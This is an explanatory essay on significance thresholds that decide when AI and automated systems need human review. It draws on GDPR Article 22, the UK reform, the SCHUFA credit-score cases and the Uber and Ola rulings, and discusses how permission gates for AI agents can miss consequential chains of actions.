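# Drawing the line between routine and consequential tasks when granting AI systems autonomy

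## What a significance threshold does and where it is used

A significance threshold is a test that separates tasks an AI system may finish on its own from those that need a person or some other safeguard. Tasks below the threshold are routine, and no person decides on the individual case. Tasks above it are consequential, meaning their effects are serious enough that a law or a product's rules require more care. European data-protection law has contained such a threshold since 1995, which covers decisions like the automatic refusal of a loan. Companies that sell AI systems now build their own thresholds. For example, a coding assistant may read a file without asking but need its user's approval to delete one.

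Two simpler policies would need no test at all. A person could check everything the system does, or nobody could check anything.

Checking everything gives up most of the benefit of automation. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, lists the gains: quicker decisions when there is a lot of information, more consistent criteria that an organisation can audit, and a way for small firms to run larger operations than their staff could handle. (ADM, or automated decision-making, means making decisions about people without meaningful human involvement and with legal or similarly serious effects.) Requiring a reviewer to approve every step brings the delay back. It can also cause approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions become less attentive and may stop reading requests after allowing dozens of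 harmless ones.

Checking nothing creates a different problem, because a faulty automated rule wrongs everyone it is applied to, not just the one applicant a clerk would wrong by misreading a file. The ICO warns that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect many people. Predictions about individuals always have a margin of error, and what is true of most of a population may be false of a particular person. The ICO adds that children, people in precarious finances and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision, so mistakes can do the most harm to those least likely to get them corrected.

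The threshold is a compromise between these policies. It reserves human attention for tasks where a mistake would do real damage. This works only if a person or a piece of software can identify those tasks before their effects occur.

### The gate and its two errors

The gate is the step that applies the threshold. It takes a description of what the system is about to do, such as a draft email or a refusal of credit, along with any available context, and tests it against the threshold. The test can be a fixed list of actions, a numerical score, a second AI model's judgement or a lawyer's reading of a statute. The gate then lets the task through, stops it, or sends it to a person to decide.

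A gate can fail in two ways. Its false-negative rate is the share of consequential actions it lets through as routine, and its false-positive rate is the share of routine actions it holds back as consequential.

A gate's false positives can lead a reviewer to miss consequential actions. Suppose, for illustration, that a system proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are consequential. A gate with a false-negative rate of 10 per cent lets 2 of the 20 through without review. If its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, it also holds back 49 of the 980 routine actions. If a reviewer checks everything the gate holds back, they get 67 requests a day, nearly three quarters of them unnecessary. A stricter gate might miss only 1 consequential action but have a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. The reviewer would then get 215 requests, 196 of them unnecessary, and might grow tired and approve the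 19 consequential actions along with the rest. The gate's false-negative rate does not include those misses.

Calculating these rates also requires knowing which actions were consequential, including those the gate missed, and people disagree about that for many tasks.

### Agents, tool calls and permission prompts

Until recently, most systems with such a threshold produced one kind of output, such as a credit score, and their operators could work out in advance what that output would lead to. An AI agent is harder to classify because it uses tools to run code, search a database, send messages or make payments, and it chooses the order of these steps itself as it works towards a goal.

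Each time a model uses a tool, it makes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its inputs, such as the email tool with an address and a text. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request. That software can intervene before it does so, and developers usually put the gate at that point. If the gate sends the call to a person, they see a permission prompt, a message that shows the pending call and lets them allow or refuse it. Many products also let them allow all later calls of the same kind, so people see fewer prompts and review fewer calls.

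A company that receives 400 applications for a post might give an AI agent access to the applications folder, the managers' calendars and an email account. The agent summarises the CVs for the hiring manager, schedules interviews and writes to candidates. It uses the same email tool to confirm a room booking, which seems routine, and to tell a candidate that she has been rejected, which does not. A gate that checks only which tool the agent is calling cannot distinguish the two messages.

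Summaries are less clear-cut. The ICO's guidance says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have a legal or similarly significant effect. Summarising a CV is technically much the same task, but a hiring manager with 400 applicants may read only the summary for most of them, so it could significantly affect their chances.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-developed legal threshold is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the principle beyond the courts. The GDPR kept it and added explicit references to profiling,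 the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as performance at work, health or reliability.

Article 22 applies only when three conditions hold together:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which may include profiling.
- The decision has a legal effect on the person or "similarly significantly" affects them.

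A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when a contract is cancelled or a social benefit is refused. A similarly significant effect is not legal in form but affects the person about as much. The regulation does not define the term, but Recital 71, in its explanatory preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involvement. The recruitment assistant comes close to the second example if it rejects applicants by itself, but is far from it if it only books interviews for people a manager has already chosen. Much of such a tool's daily work falls between these two cases.

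Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines issued in 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so an employer cannot avoid the article by having someone sign off each rejection if that person simply approves every score. The Court of Justice of the EU also extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

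When all three conditions are met, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) may not make the decision that way unless an exception applies. Lawyers disputed this for years. Article 22 speaks of a person's "right not to be subject to" such decisions, and a minority of scholars took this to mean that the person had to invoke the right for it to have any effect. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a study of the case law, concludes that the SCHUFA judgment settled the dispute in favour of a default prohibition. Mike also prefers that reading for a practical reason, which is that requiring people to learn of an automated decision and then object to it would put the burden on those least able to carry it.

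The exceptions are fairly wide. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For special-category data, such as health or ethnicity, the only exceptions are explicit consent and substantial public interest. Other articles require the controller to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved.

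Article 22 does not apply when a person takes a real part in a decision before it is made. A gate that sends a task to a person provides this involvement. Human intervention afterwards, at the request of the person affected, is a safeguard for a decision that a machine has already made. A company that lets its recruitment assistant reject candidates and then offers them an appeal is providing this safeguard, and it also needs one of the article's exceptions.

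### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decision-making. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, and describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

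Article 22A defines a significant decision in familiar terms, as one that produces a legal effect for the person or has a similarly significant effect. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

A significant, solely automated decision is now generally lawful in Britain without having to fall under an exception, as long as the controller puts the safeguards of Article 22C in place. The controller must give people information about the decisions taken about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

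Article 22B preserves a ban on two kinds of decision. The first is a decision based even partly on special-category data, unless there is explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. The second is a decision for which the decision-maker's data processing relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground that the same Act created. The first ban could affect the recruitment assistant, because CVs mention disabilities and trade-union posts, and an employer whose software takes such details into account when it rejects people may still be subject to the ban. Article 22D allows ministers to redefine by regulation what counts as significant.

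Section 80 also amends the rules for the police and the intelligence services, which draw the line between machine and human decisions differently from the general rule and from each other. For law enforcement, only adverse effects count, whereas the general rule covers effects of any kind. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. This is a much weaker requirement than meaningful involvement, since a person may have the chance to intervene and never use it.

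The ICO breaks the general rule into three questions: does the system make a decision about a person, is that decision significant, and is it solely automated? It advises organisations to consider the questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for the human reviewer at the wrong point in the process. For example, an employer might point to the manager who decides whom to hire and overlook the software that had already selected which applicants the manager would see.

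Such a mistake can still do harm under a more permissive rule. If the employer wrongly treats the early sift as routine, rejected candidates never learn that a machine decided, so they are unlikely to contest the decision.

### The proposed EU reform

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would recast Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a statement of the conditions under which they are allowed. It would also loosen the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, an automated decision is not necessary if a human could have made it instead, and a human nearly always could. The Commission wanted to rule that reading out.

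The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, resisted the first change and accepted the second. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from a Council draft in March. The Council's April Presidency note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" while clarifying the contract exception. Its June draft mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took the same position, stating that a human's ability to take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. This would matter a good deal to an employer with 400 applications, because it removes the most obvious objection to calling an automated sift necessary.

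None of this is law. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors considered a compromise on 7 October 2026 without adopting it, then agreed the Council's mandate two weeks later. The late changes Rijo describes concern trade secrets and small companies, not automated decisions. The European Parliament, whose members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, still had no position, and negotiations cannot start without one. The package was still a proposal in mid-November, when Turki (2026) covered a European Trade Union Institute study in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. According to the study, the package would weaken the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU. In December 2026 Article 22 still applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

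The British reform and the European proposal both concern what may happen to a decision above the threshold. Neither makes it easier to tell whether a decision is above it, which still depends on the phrase about similarly significant effects. Anyone who relies on such a test, in a statute or in an agent's permission settings, needs to know whether it can be defined clearly enough that competent people would put the same task on the same side of the line. They also need to know whether a gate can apply it reliably, before the task takes effect and across thousands of tasks a day.

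## Where one decision begins and ends

Anyone who applies a significance threshold must first choose what to apply it to. An employer that uses software to shortlist job applicants could apply it to the software's ranking of each applicant, the manager's choice from the shortlist, or the whole process from advertisement to contract. The ranking has no effect until someone uses it, and a human makes the choice from the shortlist, so neither looks like an automated decision with a serious effect, but the whole process may well be one. Neither the GDPR nor its British version defines "decision", so courts and regulators have had to determine case by case where one begins and ends. The leading case concerns a German credit score.

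### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to pay their debts. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union case usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

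Hesse's data-protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court went through the article's three conditions. It read "decision" broadly, because Recital 71 mentions decisions that "may include a measure", and found that the word covered the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The score was plainly automated. For the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

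The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA's work would be mere preparation and SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to anyone. The bank might have to explain, but it generally does not know how the score came about. A rejected applicant would then have nobody to ask, and companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The Court therefore held that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision. (The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and exempts some preparatory tasks from its strictest rules.)

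The judgment depends on looking for two of the conditions in two different places:

| What counts as the decision | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score, ignoring what the bank does with it | Yes | No | No |
| The refusal, if a bank employee takes a real part in it | No | Yes | No |
| The score, together with the effect it has through the bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |

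All three rows describe the same events. SCHUFA argued that the refusal was the decision. The Court combined the automation in SCHUFA's computers with the effect of the banks' behaviour, and the case falls within the article only when the two are combined.

Commentators disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, suggest that cases without the gap in protection may deserve different treatment. There is no such gap when an employer runs its own ranking software, because the same organisation controls the ranking and makes the final choice. Mike reads the judgment more broadly, as a bar on splitting any decision into phases to escape the rules. This broader reading fits the Court's definition of "decision" better, although the Court's practical argument supports the narrower one.

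### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The Wiesbaden judges asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. The Court of Justice adopted their phrase and their finding of fact, so it did not have to decide how strongly a lender must rely on the score.

Suppose one lender refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores, a second refuses 70 per cent, and a third asks them for payslips before deciding. The first is close to the situation in the judgment, but there is no threshold for judging the other two. It is also unclear whether a court should look at a lender's general habits or only at the refusal in dispute, and who has to prove what happened inside the bank. Boardman and Lölfing add that credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone, so they think the judgment rests on a questionable premise and will be difficult to apply. A contract clause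 is weak evidence of what a lender does with thousands of small applications, but their objection shows an awkward feature of the test, which is that whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on another company's conduct.

German courts soon disagreed about all of this. (LG is a regional court, and OLG is a higher regional court, which hears appeals.) The claimant in LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025) had a score of 9.91 per cent although his SCHUFA record showed no missed payments. SCHUFA argued that lenders also consider income and assets, which it has no information about. The judges accepted that, but reasoned that companies do not pay for information that makes no difference to them. They added that a score need not be the only reason for a refusal. They ordered SCHUFA to stop producing his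 score by purely automated means and awarded him €1,000.

Five weeks later, LG Bayreuth ruled more narrowly in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). The claimant had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused her. The court presumed, subject to rebuttal, that SCHUFA's customers rely heavily on the scores they pay for. It thought that in mass lending a bank would very rarely look at an application again after a bad score, but that for much larger loans even a good score was probably one criterion among several. It awarded her €3,000 but declined to rule on SCHUFA's scoring in general. SCHUFA remains free to calculate scores until it sends a particular score to a customer that relies on it heavily.

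LG Bamberg assessed the scoring itself, while LG Bayreuth assessed each use of a score by a particular lender separately. On the Bayreuth approach, the same score could count as a decision when it goes to a lender offering €3,000 but not when it goes to a mortgage bank. The mortgage involves more money, but the score is less likely to count as a decision there because the bank checks more things.

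According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the higher regional courts asked more of claimants on appeal, consistently requiring specific proof that the score had determined the disputed refusal. OLG München (2025) held that Article 22 does not protect against the mere creation of a score. *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), OLG Bamberg's notice that it intended to dismiss an appeal, shows how hard such proof is to supply. The claimant had only a vague suspicion that they had lost a tenancy because of a score. The judges saw no duty on SCHUFA to provide the missing evidence, since it could not know what the landlord was thinking, and they remarked that another applicant might have offered more rent.

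Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, addressed the problem of proof on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the claimants in four parallel cases already had their scores and the kinds of data behind them, and wanted to know how the procedure worked. The appeal court in Dresden had required SCHUFA to disclose the weights almost automatically. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) explains that the Federal Court rejected such a general duty and held that SCHUFA owes the fuller explanation only once a score has had a noticeable effect on a contract. But the court also made that effect easier to prove. If a refusal comes soon after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will presume that the score caused it.

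That presumption would help a claimant who cannot see how a bank made its decision. It will sometimes be wrong, because a landlord may refuse someone shortly after seeing their score but do so because another tenant would pay more. It also does not quantify how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and it can be used only after a refusal. Hubrig complains that this turns a right to understand automated assessment into a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

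The consequences of calling a score a decision are also changing. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA must explain the factors and weights behind a score of 85.96 per cent given to a consumer whose loan application later failed. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. According to PayTechLaw, the proposal for it was an attempt to create a specific legal basis for calculating scores under one of Article 22's exceptions. If that basis is valid, a German score could count as a decision and still be lawful.

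### Decisions taken in stages

SCHUFA's case involved one automated step and one later choice, but many processes have more. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) examines these processes, which they call multi-stage profiling. In Mike's account of their analysis, it is ambiguous where in such a process the decision lies, and whether to judge significance from each outcome or from the cumulative effect. Anyone who looks only at the last output can miss earlier automated steps that had already fixed the result.

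Where a decision begins and ends matters a great deal for an employer with 400 applications and one post. Suppose software rejects 100 applicants who lack a certificate and another 240 who rank poorly. A manager then reads the remaining 60 applications, interviews 12 people and hires one. If only the last step counts as the decision, a person made it, even though software rejected 340 of the applicants.

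An average applicant starts with a 1 in 400 chance of the job, so the software's first cut takes very little from each person it removes. An applicant rejected after an interview loses a 1 in 12 chance. If each step is judged separately by the chance lost, the software's step is the least significant and the manager's is the most, even though the software rejects 340 people whose applications nobody has read.

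Treating the whole process as one decision corrects this, but it includes too much. Checking the manager's diary and correcting spelling in the invitations are also part of hiring someone. If every task that contributes to a consequential outcome counts as consequential, a gate will stop almost all of them.

Mike also cites Davis and Schwemer, who would extend "decision" to recommendations and intermediate outputs that effectively shape what happens to a person. Mike expects courts to put substance over form when a company splits a process into small steps to avoid appearing to make a decision. That covers deliberate evasion, but an employer may have bought its tools one at a time without ever thinking about the sequence. In that case, someone still has to judge how much influence an output needs to "effectively shape" the result, which is the same question of degree as with "draws strongly".

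### Rules that a human set in advance

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March, defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A decision requires some evaluation of personal information, beyond applying a rule that a human has already set. Software that only compares a fact with such a rule makes no decision under this definition.

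The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. When the system rejects a card, the ICO considers that the human who set the rule made the decision. It contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses people's rental history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals" to determine whether they may rent expensive properties. The platform makes a decision because it evaluates the person.

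Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman considered a rule about as simple as the one for payment cards. As Mike recounts, the lender Svea Ekonomi automatically excluded credit applicants based on an age threshold alone. Someone at the company had picked the age, and the software only compared it with the applicant's. The Ombudsman found in 2019 that the automatic exclusion fell within Article 22, and ordered the company to tell people about the logic of the decision, its role in the assessment and its consequences.

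The difference in stakes does not reconcile the two positions. Losing a loan is worse than having to find another card, but that affects whether a decision is significant, and the ICO says the card system makes no decision at all. The difference between EU and British law does not help much either, since neither text defines "decision".

A more promising approach is to ask what the rule measures. The type of card determines whether a shop can take the payment. Svea Ekonomi used age to predict whether someone would repay, and the Ombudsman objected that age alone describes neither solvency nor willingness to pay. The age limit was therefore a crude evaluation of people. On this reading both authorities can be right, because a fixed rule produces a decision when its criterion stands in for a judgement about the person. But then the ICO's reason for its view, that a human set the rule, no longer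 matters.

The same draft also seems inconsistent with that reason in another way. In it, the ICO tells organisations that designing or building an automated system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person. Someone who writes a rule about cards also does so long before a customer arrives. An ordinary scorecard falls between the two examples. Staff choose twenty facts about an applicant, give each a number of points and refuse everyone who scores under fifty. Humans set every rule in the scorecard, but the total is an assessment of the applicant, much like the lettings platform's.

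A lender might refuse anyone whose credit score is below 90 per cent. In the ICO's view, using software to apply that cut-off might not count as a decision. The credit agency's calculation of the score probably would, because it uses personal information to reach a conclusion that may influence what the lender does. If the lender calculated the score itself, the lender would be making the decision, although the applicant would see no difference.

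### Choosing the unit for an agent

Developers of AI agents face the same choice, with more units to pick from. The smallest is the tool call. Several calls that feed into one another form a chain of commands. A session lasts from when a user opens the assistant until they close it. A delegated job is the whole task the user handed over, and it can span several sessions or agents.

Suppose the employer with 400 applications tells its agent to fill Thursday's twelve interview slots with the best candidates and tidy up the folder. The agent then:

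- opens 400 CVs;
- writes a one-line summary of each in a spreadsheet, with a mark out of ten;
- sorts the spreadsheet by mark;
- looks up the free slots in the manager's calendar;
- sends twelve invitations;
- moves the other 388 applications to a folder named "Processed".

If each file, row and email takes one call, the agent makes 1,202 calls, and there is little reason for a gate to stop any of them. Reading files changes nothing, anyone can undo a sort or a file move, and an interview invitation benefits the recipient. Yet by the end, 388 people have almost certainly lost their chance of the job. No single call rejected them, and the agent wrote no rejection email that a gate could have held back.

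A gate that works on chains of commands could do better, but it would have to trace how the marks determined the order of the rows and how that order determined who received an invitation. This is possible if the calls come close together. If the agent sorts the rows on Monday and a second agent clears the folder on Friday, a gate that examines short runs of calls would classify each step as a separate piece of clerical work.

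Treating a whole session as one decision captures more of the work, provided the agent finishes the job in one sitting. But the session may also include a room booking and a lunch order, and nobody knows its full contents until it ends. A manager could then usefully review and correct it, but the invitations would already have gone out.

The delegated job is the easiest unit to judge in advance, because picking 12 people out of 400 is clearly serious. But when the manager approves the job, the agent has not ranked anyone yet, so she has no shortlist to question. The ICO expects a reviewer to assess the particular decision while it can still change, and approving a job before it starts is closer to designing the system. If she had to approve every call within the job, she would get 1,202 prompts.

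The useful point for a person to step in is between the sort and the first invitation, when there is a list to look at and nobody has acted on it. The reasoning in SCHUFA supports the same point, since the invitations draw on the marks as strongly as they can. But the Court of Justice had a finding about how banks behave, and German courts can now work backwards from a refusal. The gate has no finding about how the manager will use the list, and no refusal to work back from. The tool call that sorts the spreadsheet is the same whatever she plans to do next. If she means to read all 400 applications herself before Thursday, the sort is a convenience, but if she means to interview the twelve and fill the post, the sort has decided the outcome for nearly everyone else.

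## How courts and regulators judge whether an effect is significant

People who agree on what the decision is can still disagree about whether it is serious enough to need safeguards. Legal effects are the easiest to judge, because a lawyer can check whether someone's rights or status have changed. The ICO gives refusing a visa, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine as examples. A decision can also cross the threshold by affecting someone "similarly significantly". This is an open standard, like a duty to drive carefully, because it sets no measurable limit. Open standards suit legislators who cannot foresee every case, but they leave whoever handles a particular case to decide whether the effect is significant enough.

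### The criteria in the EU guidelines

In their 2017 guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities tried to give the phrase some content. An effect has to be important enough to deserve attention, which means that the decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
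- in the most extreme cases, exclude the person or discriminate against them.

The first item repeats the word "significantly", so it shows where to look for an effect but not how large it must be. The second adds duration but doesn't specify how long the effect must last. The third covers cases that few people would dispute.

An effect needs to meet only one of these criteria to count as significant. Losing a week's wages may affect someone for only a week, but it could still qualify because it changed their circumstances. Anyone who treats duration as a requirement will therefore misclassify short but severe effects as routine.

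The guidelines also refer to a decision's potential to affect someone significantly, so a person need not have lost anything yet. A Dutch court took a similar view of SyRI, a government system that searched linked records for signs of welfare fraud. For each person it flagged, the system produced a risk report that could lead to an investigation. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting such a report had a significant effect, though not a legal one. The court took that effect into account in deciding whether the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, but did not decide whether the other conditions of Article 22 were met.

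### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The most detailed rulings on significance concern taxi drivers. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers were British, except for one who was Portuguese, and were led by two men who had just won a case in the UK Supreme Court (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

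Many of the drivers wanted evidence that the companies controlled them closely enough to be their employers. They asked for their data and for an explanation of the software that managed them. The GDPR gives people a right to such an explanation when they are subject to decisions under Article 22, so the court had to consider the companies' practices one at a time. An appeal court and a regulator later returned to several of them:

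| Practice | Amsterdam District Court, 2021 | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ola's automatic fines | Significant | – |
| Uber's ride allocation | Not significant | Court of Appeal, 2023: Uber must explain it |
| Ola's use of earnings profiles | Not shown to be significant | Court of Appeal, 2023: Ola must explain it |
| Uber's pricing | No reported ruling | Court of Appeal, 2023: significant when taken as a whole |
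| Uber's temporary blocks for suspected fraud | Not significant | Dutch regulator, 2026: unlawful (Uber has appealed) |

The fines were the easiest case. Ola's system fined drivers for rides it classified as invalid. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the court found these fines significant because they affected the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola, a reason that applies whatever the size of the fine. The court called the effect "similarly significant", but reducing what a company owes someone under a contract is very close to a legal effect, which is probably why the result was so clear. Mike adds that even modest fines had a serious cumulative effect on drivers' livelihoods and behaviour. The court ordered Ola to tell the drivers its main criteria and what part each played, so that they could check whether the fines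 were correct.

### Ride allocation and pricing

Uber's matching software affected drivers much more often than a fine would. According to van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, the software groups nearby drivers and passengers and looks for the best pairings within the group, taking account of location, direction of travel, traffic and the drivers' preferences. If a passenger has ever given a driver one star out of five, the software does not pair them again, and the driver gets another passenger from the group.

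The district court decided that this did not significantly affect drivers, but commentators explain its reasoning differently. According to van Helden, the court accepted that the software had some influence on how Uber and the drivers carried out their agreement, but thought the influence was too small. Gellert and colleagues emphasise that the drivers had not adequately explained why the effect was significant. Mike writes that the court saw only short-term economic effects, which were not "impactful, long-term or lasting".

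All three reasons may have played a part, but they have different implications for the next driver who complains. If the effect is too small, more evidence will not help much. If the drivers argued their case badly, a better-prepared group could win. If the effect was too brief, a driver might win by showing that the software had given him less work for months.

The court took a similar view of Ola's software for assigning trips, detecting irregularities and profiling drivers' earnings. According to Gellert and colleagues, the court accepted that these systems had some effect on how drivers behaved, but found no proof that the effect was significant. Ola still had to give drivers their profiles. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* that these included an "earnings profile" and a "fraud probability" score for each driver. Drivers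 could therefore see what Ola had recorded about them, but not how it used that information to assign work.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers, who had asked for explanations of Uber's matching and pricing and of the fraud scores, among other things. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions covered by Article 22. The court still granted most of the requests. Under that narrow reading, it could do so only if the decisions had legal or similarly significant effects.

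The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, drew the same conclusion. In TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, he lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores among the processes the court recognised as automated decisions under the article. Ekker represented the winning side, but his list fits the court's orders.

The appeal court therefore reversed the result on ride allocation, but it may have been the first to rule on Uber's pricing. Gellert and colleagues reviewed what the 2021 judgments held about automated decisions and mention no ruling on prices.

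As quoted by TaxiPoint, the court noted that Uber applied the pricing system to every passenger a driver carried. The court saw "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determined what a driver could earn. Suppose the software lowers a driver's pay by 60p per ride. The loss on one ride is tiny, but over 100 rides a week for 50 weeks it comes to £3,000.

The two courts may have disagreed about ride allocation partly because the drivers made a better case the second time, since the district court had found their first attempt thin. But both courts were applying the same words to the same kind of software, and those words don't specify whether to assess one ride or a year of rides. Judges will nearly always find one missed ride trivial, but will often find the effect on a driver's income significant. The choice of unit therefore seems to affect whether a decision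 is significant, just as it made it hard to say in the SCHUFA case whether there was a decision at all.

Suppose a company read the 2021 judgment and classified ride allocation as routine. A court ruling would have supported that classification for two years. After the reversal, the company would have learned that it owed drivers an explanation, when its earlier allocations had already affected their incomes.

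### Temporary blocks and lost income

Uber's software could also block a driver's account temporarily when it suspected fraud. In Mike's account, the district court did not consider these blocks significant because they were reversible. (The drivers' permanent dismissals raised a different question, about whether Uber's staff had really reviewed them.)

The Dutch data-protection authority took a much more serious view of temporary blocks in 2026. Its decision of 17 August imposed what would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began when a French human-rights association acting for more than 170 drivers complained to CNIL, the French regulator, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority examined events between 2018 and 2022, a period that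 overlaps with the one the Dutch court considered.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber automatically blocked drivers temporarily if it suspected fraud or if their customer reviews were too low, and permanently if the reviews stayed low. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber. The Dutch data protection authority found that these were prohibited, fully automated decisions.

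The fine also covers permanent blocks and a failure to inform drivers properly, so the total doesn't show how seriously the authority took the temporary blocks. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. It has appealed, and a court could still rule in its favor.

Still, the disagreement shows a weakness in using reversibility to judge significance. Uber can restore an account in seconds, but that does not recover the fares the driver missed. The district court gave weight to the fact that the block could end, and the regulator to what drivers lost before it did. Three days without work may hardly affect a driver with savings but force one whose rent is due on the second day to borrow.

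### Who has to prove the effect

In its 2021 statement, the ADCU objected that the district court had put too much of the burden of proof on workers, who had to show that they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand an explanation.

A driver has to show that the matching software significantly affects his income before he can find out how it works, but Uber holds the information he needs to show this. He sees only the rides Uber offered him. To show that the software had cost him money, he would need to know which rides it gave to other drivers nearby. The people who challenged SCHUFA had a similar problem when they tried to prove why a bank or landlord had turned them down.

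Mike thinks the obstacle for claimants is evidence, not the law itself. In Mike's view, a court could apply Article 22 to individually harmless allocations if drivers documented a loss of income or access over time. That is plausible after the appeals, but it does little to help someone who must classify a system before it starts, because there is no data yet on its effects over time.

### Mike's distinction between non-selection and assessment

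Mike also proposes a distinction that would make such cases more predictable. In a "transactional non-selection", an automated process fails to connect someone with an opportunity on one occasion, such as a ride for a driver or a delivery slot for a courier. The person's standing on the platform stays the same, and no record affects what happens next.

In a "positional assessment", the software assesses a person, for instance by flagging them, penalising them or ranking them lower, and this changes their future opportunities. Mike argues that only a positional assessment crosses the threshold, and only if the person cannot readily reverse it and it determines their access to something substantial, such as a livelihood, credit or a public benefit.

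This distinction appeals to people who build software because they can often tell from a system's design whether it stores a judgement about someone and uses it again later, but not how much a missed ride will matter to a stranger. It also fits the 2021 results on rides and fines, which Mike uses to illustrate it. A driver who misses a ride can take the next one on the same terms, but a fine is a sanction that alters his contractual rights.

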